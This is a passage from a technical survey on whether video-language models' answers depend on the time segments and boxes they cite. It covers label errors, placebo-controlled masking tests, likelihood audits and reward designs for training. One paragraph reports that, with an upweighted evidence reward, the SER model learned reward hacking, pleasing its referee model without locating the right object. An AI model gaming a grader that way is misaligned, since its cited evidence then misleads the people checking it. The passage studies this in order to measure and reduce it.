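NExT-GQA partly allows for this by counting the best-matching labelled segment, but that helps only if the annotators marked every valid moment. Suppose a boy waves at seconds 5, 18 and 30, and the labels cover only the first two. A model that cites the third wave scores zero, although a reviewer would see him wave. The rule can also penalise a model for citing all the evidence in one segment. If the labels run from second 5 to 8 and from 20 to 23, a single segment from 5 to 23 contains both but has an IoP of only 3/18, or 0.17.

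Most questions have only one labelled segment, yet models answered almost as well when given frames from outside it. A lot of usable evidence must therefore be unlabelled, though some of it only lets a model infer the answer.

### The same predictions under two sets of labels

For *TimeLens*, annotators checked three grounding benchmarks without seeing the original times. In Charades-STA, they found that 34.9% of the samples had inaccurate labels and 20.6% broke the rule that no two queries about a video should describe the same event. They corrected the errors, and a second annotator checked each correction.

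Jin and colleagues found 870 test queries worded identically in the old and new versions and scored the same predictions against both sets of labels. The table shows R@0.5, in percent, for some of the models.

| Model | Original labels | *TimeLens* labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on original labels | 62.2 | 33.1 |
| TimeZero | 71.3 | 36.1 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |
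| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.1 | 53.7 |
| TimeLens-8B | 43.2 | 62.4 |

For nine models, the rankings under the two sets of labels have a Spearman correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the difference in rankings could be due to chance, because the models' scores are close together. All nine are Qwen2.5-VL-7B or versions trained from it, and under the new labels they score within about six points of each other. With 870 queries, each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

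Comparing TimeLens-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built from, provides stronger evidence. TimeLens-8B scores 19.9 points lower than Qwen3-VL-8B under the original labels and 8.7 points higher under the new ones, and both differences are well outside the margin of error. When Jin and colleagues trained TimeLens-8B further with the original labels, its scores reversed, to 67.0% on the original labels and 42.9% on the new ones. So training teaches a model where events are and also where a particular group of annotators would draw their boundaries.

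Much of the error in reported segments is in their length. Jin and colleagues kept the midpoint of every interval that TimeLens-8B predicted for the full Charades-STA test set, but set every length to 8 seconds. R@0.5 under the original labels rose from 41.7% to 67.8%. Giving each interval the exact length of its label instead raised the score to 68.5%. Over a quarter of the queries had therefore failed even though the prediction was centred well enough to pass.

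An IoU threshold makes such failures unavoidable when lengths differ enough. As Huang, Devereux and Wang point out, two intervals with the same midpoint and lengths $W$ and $g$ have

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\min(W, g)}{\max(W, g)}$$

A three-second interval at the centre of an eight-second label has an IoU of 0.375 and fails, though it may show the whole action. It would pass under NExT-GQA's IoP rule.

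### Matching segments without seeing the event

A segment can also match the label by chance or because the model tends to predict certain positions. On Charades-STA, the fixed window over the first ten seconds scores 31.7%, about two thirds of the 48.0% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores in the same study. Some queries also reveal when their event occurs. *TimeLens* gives the example of "ending credits", which a model can locate without using the video.

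Jin and colleagues turned every frame black but kept each video's length, to see how often models would still give an interval. The table shows the percentages of all Charades-STA queries for which a model gave an interval and for which that interval was correct.

| Model | Gave an interval | Correct interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, query before the video | 57.8 | 9.2 |
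| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on 2,400 labelled events | 78.4 | 14.0 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 100.0 | 15.3 |

Fine-tuning made the model answer without evidence far more often and guess more accurately. But the answer rate also depends on the prompt. Placing the query before the video raised the rate from 12% to 58% without any training, and no model refused to answer about a black video under VideoChat-R1's prompt. A high answer rate, like high blind accuracy, doesn't prove that a model ignores a real video.

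Guessing also explains little of the improvement in at least one trained model. Jin and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, with IoU as the reward. The trained model found the correct interval for 666 queries that the original had missed. When the frames were black, it got only 4.5% of these queries right. The fixed window was correct on 26% of them, a lower rate than on all queries.

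In multiple-choice VideoQA, a model can also choose an option based on its wording and then look for a moment that fits. The second step is the Charades-STA task of locating the moment a sentence describes. Better timing or labelling would not reveal that the model chose its answer first.

### How far a segment shifts the odds

A rough calculation shows that, in a short video, a match or a miss reveals little about whether a model used the labelled moment. Suppose that the model used that moment for half of its correct answers. Suppose also that it cites a passing segment 57% of the time when it used the moment, the best rate in the scan experiment, and 32% of the time when it did not, the rate of the fixed window. A passing segment then raises the probability that the model used the labelled moment from 50% to 64%, and a failed one lowers it to 39%. Both rates come from Charades-STA, so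 they indicate only the order of magnitude for VideoQA, but neither result would be enough to determine whether the model used the labelled moment for a particular answer.

A reported segment that matches the evidence is more informative in a long video. Guesses almost never match the evidence in CG-Bench, so a model that cites the correct 20 seconds of a half-hour video has very probably detected the event. It may still have chosen its answer first and looked for the event afterwards.

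## Tests of whether an answer depends on the segment it cites

A more direct test of whether an answer depends on a segment is to remove the segment from the video and ask the question again. Suppose a model answers that the baby fell and cites seconds 12 to 18. If it gives the same answer when those seconds are blacked out, it can answer without them. If the answer changes, the cause may be the lost evidence, but it may also be the mask itself. Ordinary videos rarely contain stretches of black, so a mask can change a model's answer wherever it is placed.

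To separate the two effects, researchers also apply a placebo mask, which blacks out an equal amount of the video elsewhere. They then subtract the loss under the placebo mask from the loss under the evidence mask. The correction can be large. In one experiment by Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, a placebo mask over 8.7% of the picture area flipped 5.5% of the correct answers, while the evidence mask flipped 10.2%. When Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the placebo mask did no harm. The placebo mask's effect depends on the model, the task and the mask, so researchers have to measure it each time.

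A placebo mask also works only if the cited segment covers no more than half of the video, because an equally long mask must fit in the rest. If a model cites the whole video, masking the cited segment is the same as a blind run.

### Three runs of the same model

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy apply this design to evidence that the model itself cites. They trained small models to write a chain of steps before each answer. Every step contains a sub-question, a short reply, a time span and a box that marks a region of the picture. The models see 16 frames of each video. The self-citation test then takes three runs:

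1. The model answers with the original video, and software records every box that it cites.
2. The model answers again with those boxes blacked out on the cited frames.
3. The model answers again with black boxes of the same sizes on the same frames, but at random positions.

The model writes a new chain in each run, but only its answers count. Let $S$ be the set of items that the model answered correctly in the first run, and $y_i^{\text{cited}}$ its answer to item $i$ in the second. The flip rate for the cited boxes is

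$$f_{\text{cited}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[y_i^{\text{cited}} \text{ is wrong}]$$

The flip rate for the placebo, $f_{\text{placebo}}$, uses the answers from the third run in the same way. The difference between the two rates is the cite gap:

$$\Delta = f_{\text{cited}} - f_{\text{placebo}}$$

The test needs no human labels, since the model supplies the regions. The cite gap can't exceed $f_{\text{cited}}$, because the placebo rate can't be negative. If masking the cited regions flips only 2% of the answers, the gap is at most 0.02, whatever the placebo.

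In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions correctly. The cited mask flips 40 of these answers and the placebo mask flips 12, 8 of which the cited mask also flips.

| | Placebo flips the answer | Placebo leaves it correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited mask flips the answer | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Cited mask leaves it correct | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The flip rates are 0.20 and 0.06, so the gap is 0.14. The 8 answers that both masks flip and the 156 that neither flips cancel out, and the gap depends only on the other two cells: $(32 - 4)/200 = 0.14$. With $b = 32$, $c = 4$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is

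$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{36 - 3.92}}{200} \approx 0.028$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 0.08 to 0.20. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

The formula assumes that the 200 answers are independent. If several concern the same question or video, the real uncertainty is usually larger. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all answers to the same question together, and recompute the gap. They repeat this 2,000 times to see how much the gap varies.

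If the two masks are equally disruptive, disruption alone would explain about 4 of the 32 answers that only the cited mask flipped. The other 28 probably depended on the cited evidence. Some of the 160 answers that survived the cited mask may have depended on it too, if the model found a substitute once the evidence was gone, so a gap of 0.14 doesn't mean that 14% of the citations are faithful.

### Cited boxes on synthetic and real videos

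Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained models built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, which have 3 and 2 billion parameters. Their two benchmarks were NExT-QA and CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects with an exact record of every event. They turned each answer option into a separate yes-or-no item, so the correct answers below include correct rejections of wrong options. The table gives flip rates in percent and gaps in percentage points, pooled over several models. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

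| What the evidence mask covers | Evidence mask | Placebo mask | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| CLEVRER, decisive objects on every frame | 56.3 | 6.7 | 49.5 |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA, named entities on every frame | 10.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

On CLEVRER, blacking out the cited boxes flipped about twice as many correct answers as the placebo. On NExT-QA, it made almost no difference. The two pooled figures cover different sets of models, but a model tested on both benchmarks with the same weights shows the same contrast, with a cite gap of 0.089 on CLEVRER and 0.003 on NExT-QA.

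The usual check, whether a cited box surrounds the thing that the step names, would not have revealed this difference. On CLEVRER, 76% to 78% of the cited boxes overlapped well with the named object for four of the five models. On NExT-QA, 60% to 62% overlapped well with what an object detector found, compared with 17% to 19% for random boxes of the same size. The NExT-QA result is somewhat inflated because a detector of the same family had produced the training boxes. A person who judged 301 of the steps found the box on the named entity in only 52% of them.

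Badly placed boxes don't explain the small gap. Even on items where every cited box matched the detector, the five models' gaps ranged from −0.001 to 0.011.

The gap between the cited boxes and the placebo remains small after accounting for other possible explanations. No mask can flip answers that never depended on the video, but 29% of the correct NExT-QA answers flipped when every frame was black. Among those, masking the cited boxes flipped 4.5% and masking the placebo flipped 3.9%. The gap was only 0.007 on the correct options, which leaves out the correct rejections of wrong options that rarely flip and so dilute the average. The placebo also covered 38% to 40% of the cited area on NExT-QA, because large boxes at random positions often overlap, and this could hide a real effect. On items without any overlap, the gaps were still between 0.000 and 0.006.

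### Unused evidence or a substitute on other frames

The gap may be small because the models did not use the cited boxes, or because they used them but found the same content in other frames after masking. A typical NExT-QA citation covers two of the 16 frames, but the entity it names is visible in about 14. If a model cites a dog at second 3 and the dog stays in view until second 35, a black box at second 3 removes very little.

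For their second test, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore masked the entity that the chain named in every frame where the detector found it. The placebo masked boxes of the same sizes that avoided the entity. The entity mask flipped 10.2% of the correct answers, and the placebo flipped 5.5%. On the correct options alone, the rates were 18.0% and 7.6%. The answers depended on the entities that the chains named, but hardly at all on the particular boxes that the chains cited.

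This result makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. A model could have taken the dog from frames it never cited and ignored the two it did cite. The researchers mention another sign in favour of the second explanation. When they blacked out a cited box, the new chain cited the same box in only 14% to 17% of steps, and in most of the other steps it cited a different box on the same frame. But the citations are unstable anyway, since even when a placebo mask left the answer unchanged, the model cited the same box again in only about half of the steps.

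Repeated evidence also limits the cite gap on CLEVRER. When the objects that decide the answer were masked throughout the video, 56.3% of the correct answers flipped, nearly six times as many as when the cited boxes were masked. So the models depended heavily on those objects, but the cite gap was only 0.053 because it measures dependence on the cited view of an object, and a short video usually contains many other views of it.

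The training data also help explain the weak link on NExT-QA. A larger model that already had the right answer generated the example chains, and 92 of the 100 chains the researchers inspected only located things, with sub-questions such as "Where is the white dog?". The same steps went with both a correct and a wrong option, so a model could not learn from them which option to choose. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore consider the small gap unsurprising, and they argue that a check on box placement could not detect this problem.

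A positive gap doesn't show that a model reached its answer through the steps it wrote. On CLEVRER, models that write no chain depend on the annotated evidence about as much as models that do. The gap can also depend on what the placebo covers. In a nearly empty scene, a random box mostly covers the floor, and covering any object may hurt performance more than covering floor. One model's gap of 0.030 on CLEVRER shrank to 0.007, with an interval that included zero, on items where the placebo covered another object. The other four models still had clear gaps under this stricter control.

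Most importantly for grounded VideoQA, the test masks only boxes on the cited frames, not whole segments. If the mask covers the baby, the rest of the frame still shows its mother running towards it. The cited boxes on NExT-QA covered about 4% of the total area of the 16 frames, whereas two complete frames would cover 12.5%. Blacking out every frame in a cited segment could therefore change far more answers, but we can't estimate how many more from these results.

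The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only their own models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and that they tested only one of the two base models on NExT-QA and only two trained models with the entity mask. They tested no grounded video models released by others.

### The likelihood of one fixed answer

Counting flipped answers can miss a large drop in confidence and exaggerate a small one. Suppose a model gives "it fell" a probability of 0.95, which drops to 0.55 when the frames showing the fall are blacked out. The answer doesn't flip, although the model has become much less certain. If another model gives "it fell" 0.41 and "it was hungry" 0.40, and blacking out the frames shifts these to 0.39 and 0.42, the answer flips even though the probabilities barely changed.

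The problem is worse in event localisation, where the answer is an interval. If a model cites seconds 13 to 24 for the original video and seconds 2 to 9 after the edit, the two intervals don't show whether it located the event only in the original video or guessed both times.

Jin and colleagues avoid this with what they call a fixed-answer audit. They supply the labelled interval as if the model had written it, instead of letting the model write a new one, and record the probability the model gives to each token in the interval. The answer is the same for every version of the video, so any change in its probability comes from the edit.

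In one of their examples, the query is "another person is fixing a doorknob", and the event lasts from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. The researchers score this interval on the original video $x$, on a version $x_E$ with the event's frames blacked out, and on a version $x_O$ with as many frames blacked out elsewhere. For the query $q$ and the labelled interval $y^*$, let

$$\ell(x) = \log p(y^* \mid x, q)$$

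be the log-likelihood of the interval, averaged over its tokens. The evidence drop, $d_E = \ell(x) - \ell(x_E)$, is what the interval loses when the event is masked. The placebo drop, $d_O = \ell(x) - \ell(x_O)$, is what it loses when the mask falls elsewhere. Subtracting the second from the first gives the audit's measure:

$$\psi = d_E - d_O$$

Suppose the average log-likelihood is −0.50 on the original video, −0.80 with the event masked and −0.55 with the placebo mask. Then the evidence drop is 0.30, the placebo drop is 0.05 and $\psi$ is 0.25. If both masks lower the log-likelihood equally, $\psi$ is zero, however large the drop. Jin and colleagues average the placebo drop over three random choices of frames to reduce the effect of an unrepresentative choice.

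On questions where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own interval was correct, $\psi$ was between 0.18 and 0.23. A $\psi$ of 0.2 means that the answer's tokens are on average (geometric mean) about 18% less probable under the evidence mask than under the placebo mask, since $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. The placebo drop was −0.06, so blacking out other frames made the labelled interval slightly more probable.

These values look small compared with the effect when the model wrote new intervals, where masking the event's frames removed 69% of the accuracy that remained under the placebo mask. One likely reason is that the log-likelihood averages over every token, including the answer's fixed wording and digits that are easy to predict from earlier ones. A small $\psi$ therefore doesn't mean that a model can find the event without its frames. Scores like this are better suited to comparing models that answer in the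 same format, and Jin and colleagues use them mainly to compare models before and after training.

The placebo in this audit masks the same number of frames as the evidence mask, but not always in the same arrangement. An event occupies an unbroken stretch, whereas randomly chosen frames are usually scattered, so each black frame may have an intact neighbour that shows nearly the same thing. The scored answer also names the times that the evidence mask blacks out, so a model might assign a higher or lower probability to the interval from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds just because the screen is black then. This second problem doesn't arise in VideoQA, where an answer such as "it fell" mentions no time.

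Jin and colleagues use checks that partly test whether an answer depends on the segment it cites. In one, they replace the frames with frames from another video instead of black frames. In another, they use videos with two labelled events and mask one event or the other. They keep scoring the interval of the first event but change the query to name the second. If the model relies on the frames of the event named in the query, changing the query should also change which mask lowers the score more.

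The audit could be adapted to citations in VideoQA. Researchers would score the model's chosen option and mask the segment it cited, which amounts to the comprehensiveness score from *ERASER* with a placebo subtracted. This would require access to the probability the model assigns to a given text. The self-citation test needs only the answers, so it would also work on a commercial service that returns nothing else.

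### Evidence that nothing else can replace

On NExT-QA, masking one piece of evidence may have little effect because other frames and the wording of the question often reveal the answer. *TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes many of these other clues with a benchmark of 350 pairs of videos. The two videos in a pair show different earlier events but end with the same footage, typically lasting half a minute. They share a question and answer options, but the correct answers differ.

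A model sees each video separately, and the researchers' PairAcc score gives it credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly. A model that relies only on the wording or the final footage cannot tell the two videos apart, so it would fail every pair if it always gave the same response to the same input.

For 175 of the pairs, annotators marked the objects or actions that determine the answer. Software covered these regions with grey boxes, which could move with an object. The placebo used boxes of equal area that left the evidence visible. Both videos in a pair got the same boxes at the same times, so the boxes could not reveal which video was which. The boxes covering the evidence appeared for about 14 seconds per video on average.

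The experiment covered 23 configurations, each a model with a particular way of receiving the video. The table gives PairAcc in percent for four of them. OneStreamer, a streaming system, processes the video as it arrives and keeps only a summary of older footage.

| | Original | Placebo mask | Evidence mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.4 | 90.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 82.9 | 81.7 | 12.0 |
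| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.7 | 32.0 | 1.1 |
| OneStreamer | 21.1 | 24.0 | 0.0 |

The placebo mask changed PairAcc by at most 3.4 points in any configuration. With the evidence masked, no configuration scored above 18.9%, although a few already scored near zero on the original videos.

PairAcc exaggerates the fall slightly, since one wrong answer fails the pair. But accuracy on single videos also fell, to between 38% and 46%, close to the roughly 40% that random guessing would score on the full benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, fell from 95.1% to 46.3%. So when the pairs rule out easier ways to answer and the mask removes the evidence wherever it appears, the models have little information left to answer from.

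Yang and colleagues show that a large current model can depend on specific visual evidence. They don't show that it would cite that evidence, because human annotators chose the masked regions and the models cited nothing. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy masked what the models cited, but they tested only small models. Neither experiment tests whether a large commercial model's answers depend on whole segments that the model cites.

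### Keeping only the cited clips

The opposite edit keeps the evidence and removes everything else. In *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present*, Cui, Geng and colleagues (2026) used it to check the questions in StreamRecall, a benchmark built on recordings of cooking, assembly and other everyday activities. Each question has, on average, about three designated pieces of evidence. They gave a video-language model only those clips and sent a question on to human review only if the model's answer matched the proposed one.

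Reviewers then confirmed that the clips contained everything needed for the answer, and removed questions for which two separate sets of clips would each have been enough. Removing these questions would make masking tests much easier to interpret, because a model that still answers correctly with those clips masked can't have found the same evidence elsewhere. It must have guessed or relied on the wording, on what usually happens or on indirect clues. This depends on reviewers noticing every alternative set of clips in recordings that average almost 18 minutes.

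The clips in this check come from the benchmark, not from citations by the models under test. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the check also has no control, so a question whose wording gives away the answer would pass with any clips or none.

To test a model's own citations in this way, researchers would need to compare the cited segment with an equally long segment from elsewhere in the video. Suppose that, of the 200 correct answers in the invented example, 150 stay correct when the model sees only the segment it cited, and 130 stay correct when it sees only the other segment. The difference is just 0.10 (0.75 against 0.65), so the 150 alone would make the evidence of sufficiency look stronger than it is. A number like 130 is realistic, since the text-only models in the NExT-GQA experiments gave about two thirds of the correct answers that the models with video gave.

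Keep-only tests can also show how often evidence has a substitute. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, looked for small sets of frames that preserve a model's prediction when all the other frames are missing. The models in this study classify actions and don't answer questions. If $\Phi(V)_c$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$ with the whole video $V$, and $\Phi(V_S)_c$ is the probability with only the frames in $S$, the set $S$ counts as sufficient if

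$$\frac{\Phi(V)_c - \Phi(V_S)_c}{\Phi(V)_c} \leq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest relative drop that the researcher accepts. With $\tau = 0.1$, for instance, a probability of 0.80 may fall to 0.72.

The search first removes frames one at a time, always choosing the frame whose loss leaves the prediction strongest. It then puts frames back in reverse order of removal until the restored frames are enough to preserve the prediction. It sets those frames aside and repeats the process with the rest. For many videos, this produces several non-overlapping sets, each of which preserves the prediction by itself. In a clip of a camera approaching an object, two frames were enough, one from far away and one from close up.

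If two such sets exist, masking either one leaves the other, so the prediction stays the same. Neither set would then appear necessary in a masking test, and the cite gap could be small, even if the model uses both sets when given the whole video.

But finding a sufficient set of frames doesn't prove that the model relied on it. Wijayasingha replaced missing frames with copies of the nearest earlier frame that remained, and the selected sets often made the models more confident than the full video did. For one classifier on UCF101, a collection of short action videos, the probability of the predicted class was on average 41% higher than on the full video. The search had kept frames that favour the prediction and dropped frames that weaken it, so the model's input was quite unlike the original video.

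Using two tests, one that masks the cited segment and one that keeps only that segment, would distinguish cases that look alike under either test alone. The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results across a set of correct answers. In the table, "more" means more than with an equally long segment from elsewhere in the video.

| Masking the cited segment | Keeping only the cited segment | Most likely explanation |
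|---|---|---|
| Flips more answers | Preserves more answers | The answers depend on the cited segments |
| Flips no more | Preserves more answers | The cited segments show the answer, but the model can also get it elsewhere |
| Flips more answers | Preserves no more | The cited segments matter only together with other frames |
| Flips no more | Preserves no more | The answers come from the wording or from other frames |

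The second row covers the case that masking alone does not resolve. That row still includes models that can use the cited segment but relied on other frames when given the whole video.

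## Training models to answer from the evidence they cite

Masking and keep-only tests can show that a model's answers do not depend on the segments it cites. The choice of reward largely determines whether training can create that dependence. Most methods reward correct answers or well-placed segments, and a model can earn both rewards without using the segment to answer.

### Correct answers through a time filter

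NExT-GQA's training questions have no time labels, so its creators tried to learn segments from the answers alone. They divided the task between two modules. With $v$ the video, $q$ the question and $A$ the answer options, the model looks for

$$a^*, t^* = \arg\max_{a,\,t}\ \Psi(a \mid v_t, q, A)\;\Phi(t \mid v, q)$$

The grounding module, $\Phi$, picks a time segment $t$. The answering module, $\Psi$, then uses $v_t$, the video filtered to that segment, to choose an answer $a$. In principle this ties the answer to the segment, because $v_t$ is the only video the answering module receives.

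The filter is a Gaussian mask, a bell-shaped curve over time. A frame at time $s$ gets the weight

$$g(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the grounding module predicts the centre $\mu$ and the width $\sigma$. Because the curve is smooth, a small shift of its centre slightly changes what the answering module receives, so training can move the centre in whichever direction makes the right answer more probable. But a smooth curve also lets in frames away from its centre. If the mask is centred at second 20 with a $\sigma$ of 5 seconds, a fall at second 14 still gets a weight of 0.49.

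This kind of training works only if the answer depends on where the mask lies, and in NExT-GQA it mostly doesn't. FrozenBiLM did almost as well with frames from outside the labelled segment as with frames from inside it, so moving the mask onto the evidence would rarely have made the right answer more probable. The model also sees the wording of the question wherever the mask lies, which weakens the training signal further.

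The full method, NG+, adds a loss that trains the mask so that the filtered video matches its own question better than other questions, some of them about the same video. This loss can adjust the mask even when the question is easy to answer. But the part of the video that best matches "why did the baby cry?" is the crying, not the fall that explains it.

The gains were small. FrozenBiLM's Acc@GQA rose from 15.8% to 17.5%, partly because it answered more questions correctly. Its share of passing segments rose by only 1.6 points. Temp[CLIP]'s mean IoU rose from 6.6% to 12.1%, but longer segments alone could produce such a rise. The question-matching loss also seems to have failed at its main purpose, since Seo and colleagues found that NG+ predicts almost the same segment for every question about a video.

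### Agreement with labelled evidence

When time labels are available, models can be trained directly to identify the correct segment. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an annotated response. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses the model generates, for example by the IoU between the stated and labelled segments, so a segment that partly overlaps the label scores higher than one that misses it entirely.

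Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If four responses earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A limit on each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the training stable.

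Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train EG-Reasoner from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,949 EG-VQA questions. The model writes eight responses per question, each with timed and described evidence first, then its reasoning, then the answer. The reward is

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

The format score is 1 if the response has the required structure. Another language model grades the answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The evidence score is the sum of the thresholded EG-F1 and the soft score, which gives partial credit for time and wording, so it can reach 2.

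The table compares versions of the training. Timing F1 scores the intervals alone, and EG-F1 also requires matching descriptions.

| Training | Relaxed accuracy | Timing F1 | EG-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 27.96 | 13.86 | 3.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.47 | 20.29 | 4.85 |
| GRPO, no evidence reward | 36.17 | 15.81 | 4.21 |
| GRPO, thresholded evidence reward only | 37.96 | 15.33 | 3.62 |
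| GRPO, full reward (EG-Reasoner) | 42.71 | 37.89 | 12.28 |

Improving a model's answers doesn't by itself improve the segments it cites. GRPO without an evidence reward raised answer scores by eight points but timing scores by only two. The same training raised VideoChat-R1-7B's answer score by eight points but lowered its timing F1 from 27.00 to 22.07.

The thresholded reward did no better on timing, probably because early responses almost never met the thresholds. If all eight responses score zero on evidence, the advantages contain no information about which evidence was better. The soft score avoids this by giving those responses different evidence scores.

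EG-Reasoner was not trained on NExT-GQA. Its Acc@GQA on that benchmark is about twice that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it still pairs a correct answer with a failed segment on more than half of all questions.

### A checker in place of time labels

A reward for overlap penalises a model that finds valid evidence outside the label. Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, replace the overlap score with a judgement by a second model, the referee. While reasoning, the trained model makes claims that each name an object, a time and a box around the object. The referee sees the frame nearest to that time, once with the box drawn on it and once cropped to the box, along with the question and the correct answer. It grades how well the region supports the correct answer ($r_i$) and how well the box fits the object ($\ell_i$). The reward averages

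$$R_i = \omega_i\, r_i\, \ell_i, \qquad \omega_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tau_i - t_i)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

over the first three claims, where $\tau_i$ is the stated time, $t_i$ the time of the nearest sampled frame and $\sigma_t$ is 2 seconds. Because $r_i$ and $\ell_i$ are multiplied, a tight box around something irrelevant earns little. The method needs only videos, questions and correct answers, with no labelled times or boxes.

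Xia and colleagues describe $\omega_i$ as suppressing claims far from any relevant frame, but the formula measures the distance to the nearest sampled frame, relevant or not. With a frame every two seconds, any stated time within the sampled stretch is at most one second from a frame, so $\omega_i$ never falls below 0.88. A claim's timing therefore affects the reward almost entirely through what the chosen frame shows.

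The referee scores what this report calls support. On 750 examples, its scores correlated with human ratings of the evidence at 0.71, while overlap with labelled boxes correlated at only 0.17. For boxes, at least, overlap is a poor measure of whether people accept the evidence. But the referee doesn't test whether the model used the region it cited. A wrong answer can still earn the evidence reward, because the referee compares the region with the correct answer, not the model's own.

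Xia and colleagues compare SER with Open-o3-Video on V-STAR, a benchmark that tests whether models can say what happens, when and where. Open-o3-Video, a 2025 model, also states times and boxes as it reasons, and its training rewards times and boxes that agree with the labels. The table gives answer accuracy and mean overlap with the labelled times and boxes, all in percent. The overlap scores are for the first of the benchmark's two question orders.

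| | Answer accuracy | Time overlap | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.5 | 15.4 | 17.0 |
| Open-o3-Video | 61.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| SER without the referee's scores | 60.0 | 26.3 | 12.4 |
| SER | 61.6 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| SER, answer reward halved | 59.1 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| SER, answer reward halved and evidence reward doubled | 59.7 | 26.4 | 0.5 |

Rewarding only the answer and the format produced nearly all of the improvement in answers and most of the improvement in times. The referee's scores mainly improved the boxes.

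The last row shows a risk of this approach. When the evidence reward was given more weight, the overlap between the model's boxes and the labelled ones fell almost to zero. Xia and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model learns to satisfy the referee without locating the right object. Accuracy stayed at 59.7%, so the answers hardly depended on whether the model could place a good box.

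### Rewarding dependence itself

Jin and colleagues train on the loss of confidence that their audit measures. Their task is event localisation, so the answer $y^*$ is the labelled interval. As in the audit, $x_E$ is the video $x$ with the event's frames edited, and $x_O$ is the placebo version. Let

$$r_\theta(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y^* \mid x, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid x, q)}$$

be how much more probable the answer is for the model in training than for a frozen copy of the starting model. Both probabilities are for the whole answer, not averages over its tokens. The loss for one edit is

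$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} ={}& \text{softplus}\big(-\beta[r_\theta(x) - r_\theta(x_E)]\big) \\
&+ \text{softplus}\big(-\beta[r_\theta(x_O) - r_\theta(x_E)]\big) \\
&+ \max\big(0,\ d_O^{\theta} - 1.25\,d_O^{\text{ref}} - 0.10\big)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth penalty that shrinks towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative.

The first term, the evidence margin, rewards the model for assigning the answer a lower probability when the event is removed. Editing other frames might lower the probability just as much, so the second term, the placebo contrast, rewards the model only if the event edit lowers it more than this placebo edit does. The third term, the placebo bound, penalises a placebo drop per token ($d_O$) that rises clearly above the starting model's.

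Suppose an answer has 18 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the starting model has no placebo drop. One model learns to lower the answer's log-likelihood by 20 when anything is edited, and another learns to lower it by 20 only when the event is edited.

| Model | Evidence margin | Placebo contrast | Placebo bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Reacts to any edit | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 1.83 |
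| Reacts only to the event | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 |

With the evidence margin alone, the last two models would have the same loss.

The full objective adds ordinary supervision on the unedited video, with a weight $\alpha$, so that the model still learns to give the right interval:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\text{NLL}_\theta(y^* \mid x, q) + \sum_{\text{edits}} w_{\text{edit}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$$

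NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. The five kinds of edit are black frames, frames from another video, pixelation, frames from another time, and shuffled frames. The weights $w_{\text{edit}}$ shift during training towards the kinds of edit the model handles badly.

To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues compare $\psi$, the evidence drop minus the placebo drop, before and after training:

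$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\left(\psi_i^{\text{trained}} - \psi_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the set of questions that both models localise correctly, so $\Gamma$ compares two ways of getting the same questions right. $\Gamma$ is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units) per token.

Training runs with different terms show that the shortcut in the example is real. All of them include the ordinary supervision.

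| Terms in the loss | Change in R@0.5, points | $\Gamma$ | Placebo drop |
|---|---|---|---|
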